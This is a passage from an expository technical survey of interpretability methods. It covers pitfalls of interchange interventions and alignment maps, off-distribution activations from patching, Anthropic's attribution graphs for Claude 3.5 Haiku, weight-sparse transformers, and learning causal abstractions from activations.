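The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Randomly initialised models of every size aligned perfectly with the algorithm, although they could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth condition. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm after training, with lower accuracy. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence that a network follows the algorithm.

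Philosophers know a similar problem from triviality arguments, according to which almost any physical system can be described as carrying out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites work on these arguments as well as Sutter and colleagues' paper.

### Limiting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which the proof does not cover. In the IOI experiment, linear maps also came closest to tracking what the model had learned. However, Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis, and these maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The restriction also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. There is evidence against this for some variables, such as days of the week, which language models can represent on a circle.

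Linear maps can also let a wrong causal model pass. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable, much as the mixture does in the copying network. A more flexible map increased this risk and could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The real variable may still exist in a non-linear form, so when simple maps fail, the paper recommends using more expressive ones together with harder test tasks.

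Testing on new inputs can expose memorisation if the inputs differ enough from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, but their interchange intervention accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. This suggests that the maps had memorised how to handle particular names. New inputs can't expose a dormant pathway that works in the same way for every sentence. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction, for example, still worked with new names and templates.

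A comparison with random weights would have revealed both, because a score that training doesn't change is not evidence of something the network learned. The eight-layer map scored as well on an untrained model as on a trained one, and the MLP direction had a counterpart in a layer with random weights.

Researchers can also require an alignment to work for several variables at once. With linear maps this is a stricter test, because each variable needs its own directions. With non-linear maps a wrong model can still pass, since the proof covers simultaneous interventions and the algorithm with two comparisons passed in practice.

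### Activations outside the normal range

In the copying network, the misleading patch sets the second hidden value to 2, although that value is 0 on every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that patching often creates activations unlike any the model naturally produces. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the highest point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures for DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

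Interchange interventions are meant to create new combinations of activations, so a departure from natural activations is not a fault in itself. Grant and colleagues consider it harmless for many claims if later layers ignore the unusual part. It becomes a problem when the unusual part activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a network with three units chooses class A if the units' total is above zero. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input raises the total to 0.5, which switches the choice to class A as intended, but the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

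When Grant and colleagues moved these activations to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the answer no longer changed. They take this to confirm that the unusual activations caused the effect. The check is inconclusive because the nearest mixture is halfway between two natural activations, and no input produces that mixture either.

Grant and colleagues' main remedy is to add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average the natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values the patch should create, then penalise the distance between the patched activations and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty also helped alignments transfer to classes they had not been trained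 on. But the penalty does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses a simpler check. It records the mean and spread of each component's normal activations, then flags patched activations that are too far from the mean, with a default threshold of 2. It labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. A correct patch can also have a large effect, so the label is only a reason to investigate. The default threshold also seems too low for large components, because by the library's printed formula, a typical normal activation with 768 dimensions would be about 28 from the mean.

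An unlimited map could let a wrong causal model pass the tests even if it had to produce activations close to normal ones. In the addition example, it could return activations almost identical to those for 30 + 2, and the network would output 32 in the usual way.

### What a passing score has to beat

A high IIA is evidence for a causal model only if the same score would be hard to reach without the proposed variable. Several comparisons can help to establish this:

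- No patch and a patch along random directions show how many tests an alignment can pass without finding anything.
- The same search on a network with random weights shows how much the alignment map can achieve by itself.
- Inputs with new names and templates show whether the map has memorised its training examples.
- A patch of the whole component shows whether the component normally passes the information on, although signals that cancel can hide it.
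- A rival algorithm, tested with the same type of map, shows whether the score favours the proposed one.

Evidence that does not come from the model's answers is also valuable. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other, and compared it with the direction that DAS had found from the answers alone. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, where identical directions would have 1 and random ones about 0.03. This is good evidence that the Name Movers use the position signal in the residual stream. The direction in the MLP layer has no comparable support.

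## Can the step from circuit to algorithm be automated or scaled up?

Search algorithms can find a circuit automatically, but people still have to work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did head by head for the IOI task. This is slow, and a large component such as an attention head plays many unrelated roles in different texts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). MLP layers are even harder to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a concept usually corresponds to a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit made of neurons can become too large to follow.

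Researchers have tried to get around this by building circuits from other units, by training networks that are easier to interpret, and by learning parts of the high-level causal model from data.

### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits from features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, instead of heads and neurons. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output, much as EAP-IG does for edges, and kept the features with the largest effects. They applied the method to a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions but relied on their gender. They inspected the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed to concern gender, which made the classifier rely on gender much less. They had to judge which features were irrelevant to the task, but they didn't have to write down an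 algorithm.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but it does not show how an MLP layer turns its inputs into its outputs. A transcoder shows this computation because researchers train it to reproduce the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

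$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ are the activations of the features that read it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active per token.

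Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, because small errors build up from layer to layer. The team therefore makes a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses as an error term, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. The local model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly, but only because these corrections force them to, so the match does not show that the two models work the same way.

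The local model makes it easy to calculate how features influence each other. If feature *s* has the activation $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s \to t}$ connects it to a later feature *t*, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to *t* is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. For one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes, which accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes. The default setting left 55 nodes, which accounted for 70%.

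People then merge the remaining features into groups called supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The model has to produce an acronym, so only the word's first letter matters here, and the team treats the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Grouping is the step that turns a circuit into something like a causal model, and it still depends on human judgement.

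### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit. Some features respond to the approximate size of each number, and later ones activate for sums around 92. Other features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate a "lookup table" feature for 6 + 9, which activates features for sums that end in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

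The network needs the lookup features as an intermediate step because of how a single feature combines its inputs. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature could detect every sum of 5 in a single step, so that it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also exceed the threshold. The feature would then wrongly be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

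To test the graph, the team reversed the sign of selected features' activations in the original model and observed the answer:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit 6 in the first number | The model answers 98 |
| Last digit 9 in the second number | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens, while the last-digit path stays intact |
| Lookup feature for 6 + 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
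| Sums ending in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

These results are good evidence for two separate paths, but weaker evidence for any exact rule. A causal model could have variables for the approximate sum and the last digit, and the rule "output the number closest to the approximate sum that has this last digit". Given 92 and 5, the rule gives 95. The team notes that 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But the rule would then give 88, which is closer to 92. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 + 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these numbers. Suppressing a feature does not set a variable to a definite new value, so it cannot test a rule as strictly as an interchange intervention can.

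The two paths show how a model can add without a separate carry variable, because the approximate sum already includes the carry. This fits the low scores for the carry in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, although that benchmark tested other models.

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. To find out whether the same features handle other sums, the team ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the fixed weights between features that were active on at least ten of these prompts. The weights showed the same general structure as the graph. This approach works less well beyond addition, because many features that are never active together still have large weights between them, and those weights have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together removes much of this interference, but changes which connections seem important.

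### Replacing Texas with California

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), has a case that comes closer to an interchange intervention. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas and from there, together with "capital", to Austin, as well as a shortcut that does not go through Texas.

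The team collected the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as a causal model with a variable for the state predicts. The team had fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

However, the experimenters chose how strongly to activate the new features, and places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation. They also report selected cases rather than a success rate over many pairs of prompts. The test shows that the state features can control the answer, but it doesn't show how often the model relies on them for other cities.

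### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. In a study of rhyming poems, for instance, they found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

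Attention is the largest omission. The graphs show what information heads copy from one position to another, but not why the heads attend to the positions they copy from. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small chooses a name mainly by attending to it, so a graph with fixed attention patterns would not explain that choice. Nor would it explain how the head in the induction circuit finds the matching position. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed in their intervention experiments, so those experiments cannot reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

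The error terms are another gap. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The graph includes the part the transcoder fails to reconstruct as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace what caused it.

A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify too much. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, using a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps between features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a process that may take place in the original model, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

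Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. When they perturbed both the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

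Some of the intervention results in the case studies are not evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, since those changes are not forced to agree in this way.

Other researchers can check the method on their own prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of publicly available models. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

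### How the choice of graph affects the conclusion

An automated search still requires choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and extracted three kinds of graph: a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, a broader graph that includes the components that supply and route its information, and the smallest tested circuit that keeps the loss within a set limit.

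Sheng and Fu then compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in each network had an overlap of 0.67, or about eight shared heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the procedure broke these ties by the heads' order in the network. When they broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16, about the same as for random groups with similar scores.

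A researcher who reported only the first figure would have concluded that the two networks share a circuit. But the low figures do not prove that the circuits differ, because two networks can use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads. In one example, Sheng and Fu saw both networks route information in a similar way through different components.

The authors' ranking of three training set-ups by the size of the resulting circuits was more stable. For each kind of graph, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented queries and keys differently. It changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. They recommend that papers state the type of graph, the threshold, the rule for ties and a random baseline.

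### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network with fewer connections instead of disentangling an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to zero during training. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so concepts are less likely to be spread over many neurons.

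On simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on their training text. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end. This circuit is almost a causal model already, with one variable for the position of the mark and one for its type.

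Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules the method out for the largest models. Sheng and Fu used much milder sparsity in models with about 416 million parameters. With 75% of the weights at zero, accuracy stayed high when the proofs came in a narrow range of formats but dropped markedly when the training data covered more formats.

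Sheng and Fu also tested what a circuit in such a model does. Some proofs combine two logical rules, and the circuits for these proofs contained components absent from the circuits for either rule alone. Ablating those components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or above. The components therefore seem to help combine the rules, although comparisons with similar sets of other components gave different results from task to task.

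A sparse model may also use a different algorithm from an ordinary model, because forcing most weights to zero is a large change to training. Even small changes in training can determine whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza algorithm for modular addition.

### Learning the causal model from activations

The methods so far leave it to people to propose the high-level variables. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn them from the activations. They assume that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors. If neurons 1 and 2 feed into a factor that affects neurons 3 and 4, this one factor explains all four connections between the two pairs. In general, neuron *i* influences neuron *j* if at least one factor links them:

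$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m} \big( Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk} \big)$$

*Q* records which neurons feed into each of the *m* factors, and *R* records which neurons each factor affects. The symbols ∨ and ∧ mean "or" and "and". Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the factors form an exact causal abstraction of it. A neuron can feed into several factors, whereas in a constructive abstraction it can belong to only one variable.

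The same connections can often be divided into factors in several ways. Assuming that every factor has anchors rules this out. Anchors are at least one neuron that feeds into no other factor and at least one that no other factor affects. A neuron that feeds into only one factor has exactly the same outgoing connections as that factor, so the factor's connections are visible in the data. The factors are then unique apart from their order. If each factor is also a linear function of its neurons, its values are unique apart from their scale and zero point.

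The learning algorithm adjusts a graph and a set of rules so that the factors predict the neurons' activations as well as possible. Constraints keep the graph free of cycles, limit the number of connections and require anchors. The user has to specify the number of factors in advance.

Saulus and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial systems with up to 128 variables and 8 known factors. Across 13 set-ups in which the factors should be recoverable up to scale, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83. When they randomly mixed the factors together, the correlation was still about 0.6 to 0.7, so 0.83 is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems.

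They then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and learned three factors from the 96 neurons of each. People would typically check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. The networks may test for divisibility by 3 in some other way, or the algorithm that learned the factors may have missed it.

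The authors did not intervene on the factors in these networks, so, as with a probe, it is unclear whether the networks use this information. The factors also come without names, so the authors interpreted them by comparing them with concepts they had thought of beforehand. This would be much harder for a task whose solution nobody knows.

### Specifying answers instead of an algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so Muratore and Mathis do without a full causal model. In their method, programmable semantic interventions, researchers specify a list of possible answers for each prompt, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how an intervention should change the network's preference among those answers.

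In one example, a question about the colour of coconuts has four options labelled X, C, P and A, and the correct one is second.

1. The list of answers is X, C, P, A, in the order of their positions.
2. Suppose the network gives C a probability of 70% and each of the others 5%. The list covers 85% of the total probability, and the second position accounts for 82% of that share.
3. In a second question with other labels, the network prefers the fourth option.
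4. If a set of directions carries the position, patching them from the second question into the first should make the network answer A.

The method learns the directions in the same way as distributed alignment search (DAS), but it takes its targets from the network's own outputs on the second question instead of from an algorithm. It can therefore pair prompts at random and doesn't need a set of correct answers.

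On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the method's best layer matched or beat the published DAS scores in nearly all of the multiple-choice and arithmetic tests. The advantage came from more data and longer training, and the two methods did about equally well when both were held equal. On one multiple-choice task, random pairs drawn from 383 prompts gave an accuracy of 90.8%, versus 91.4% for full supervision on the benchmark's chosen pairs. DAS did better on facts about cities, where the network's preferences are less clear-cut.

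Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that writes a requested answer into the directions without a second prompt. On held-out multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2 gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% when the controller used directions from DAS. For the carry in addition, the controller succeeded only 63.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.

This saves researchers from writing a complete algorithm, but they still have to decide which variable to look for. For the carry, they also have to solve each sum to list the two possible answers. Because the method does not specify how the network computes the variable, a good score is evidence for a single variable and not for an algorithm. The authors acknowledge that other directions could pass the same test, including some that work through an unrelated pathway.

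### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Researchers disagree about whether these difficulties justify changing the goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now prefer to choose a concrete safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. Earlier that year, the team found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach and the ambitious search for complete explanations as two of six directions in the field.

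Work on the IOI task supports the pragmatic side. Researchers have studied this behaviour of a small model since 2022, and in 2026 they were still finding inputs that the circuit did not cover. Attribution graphs work on much larger models but explain the model's behaviour on only a minority of prompts, and sparse networks require too much compute to replace ordinary ones. Someone who wants to detect harmful prompts does not need to know how the model recognises them, as long as the detector works.

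Researchers still have reason to keep looking for causal models, because a practical test covers only the situations in its data. A detector or an edit can succeed there for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, just as the three-step IOI algorithm gives the right answers until a sentence repeats both names. A correct causal model could help researchers predict such failures. Gao and colleagues' small circuits also show that complete explanations of simple behaviours are possible in at least some networks.

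A causal model can be useful without fully explaining every behaviour. The Texas experiment left most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation unexplained, but it tested a definite prediction about one intermediate variable. Current methods can produce such partial accounts, provided that researchers also report how often the predictions fail.
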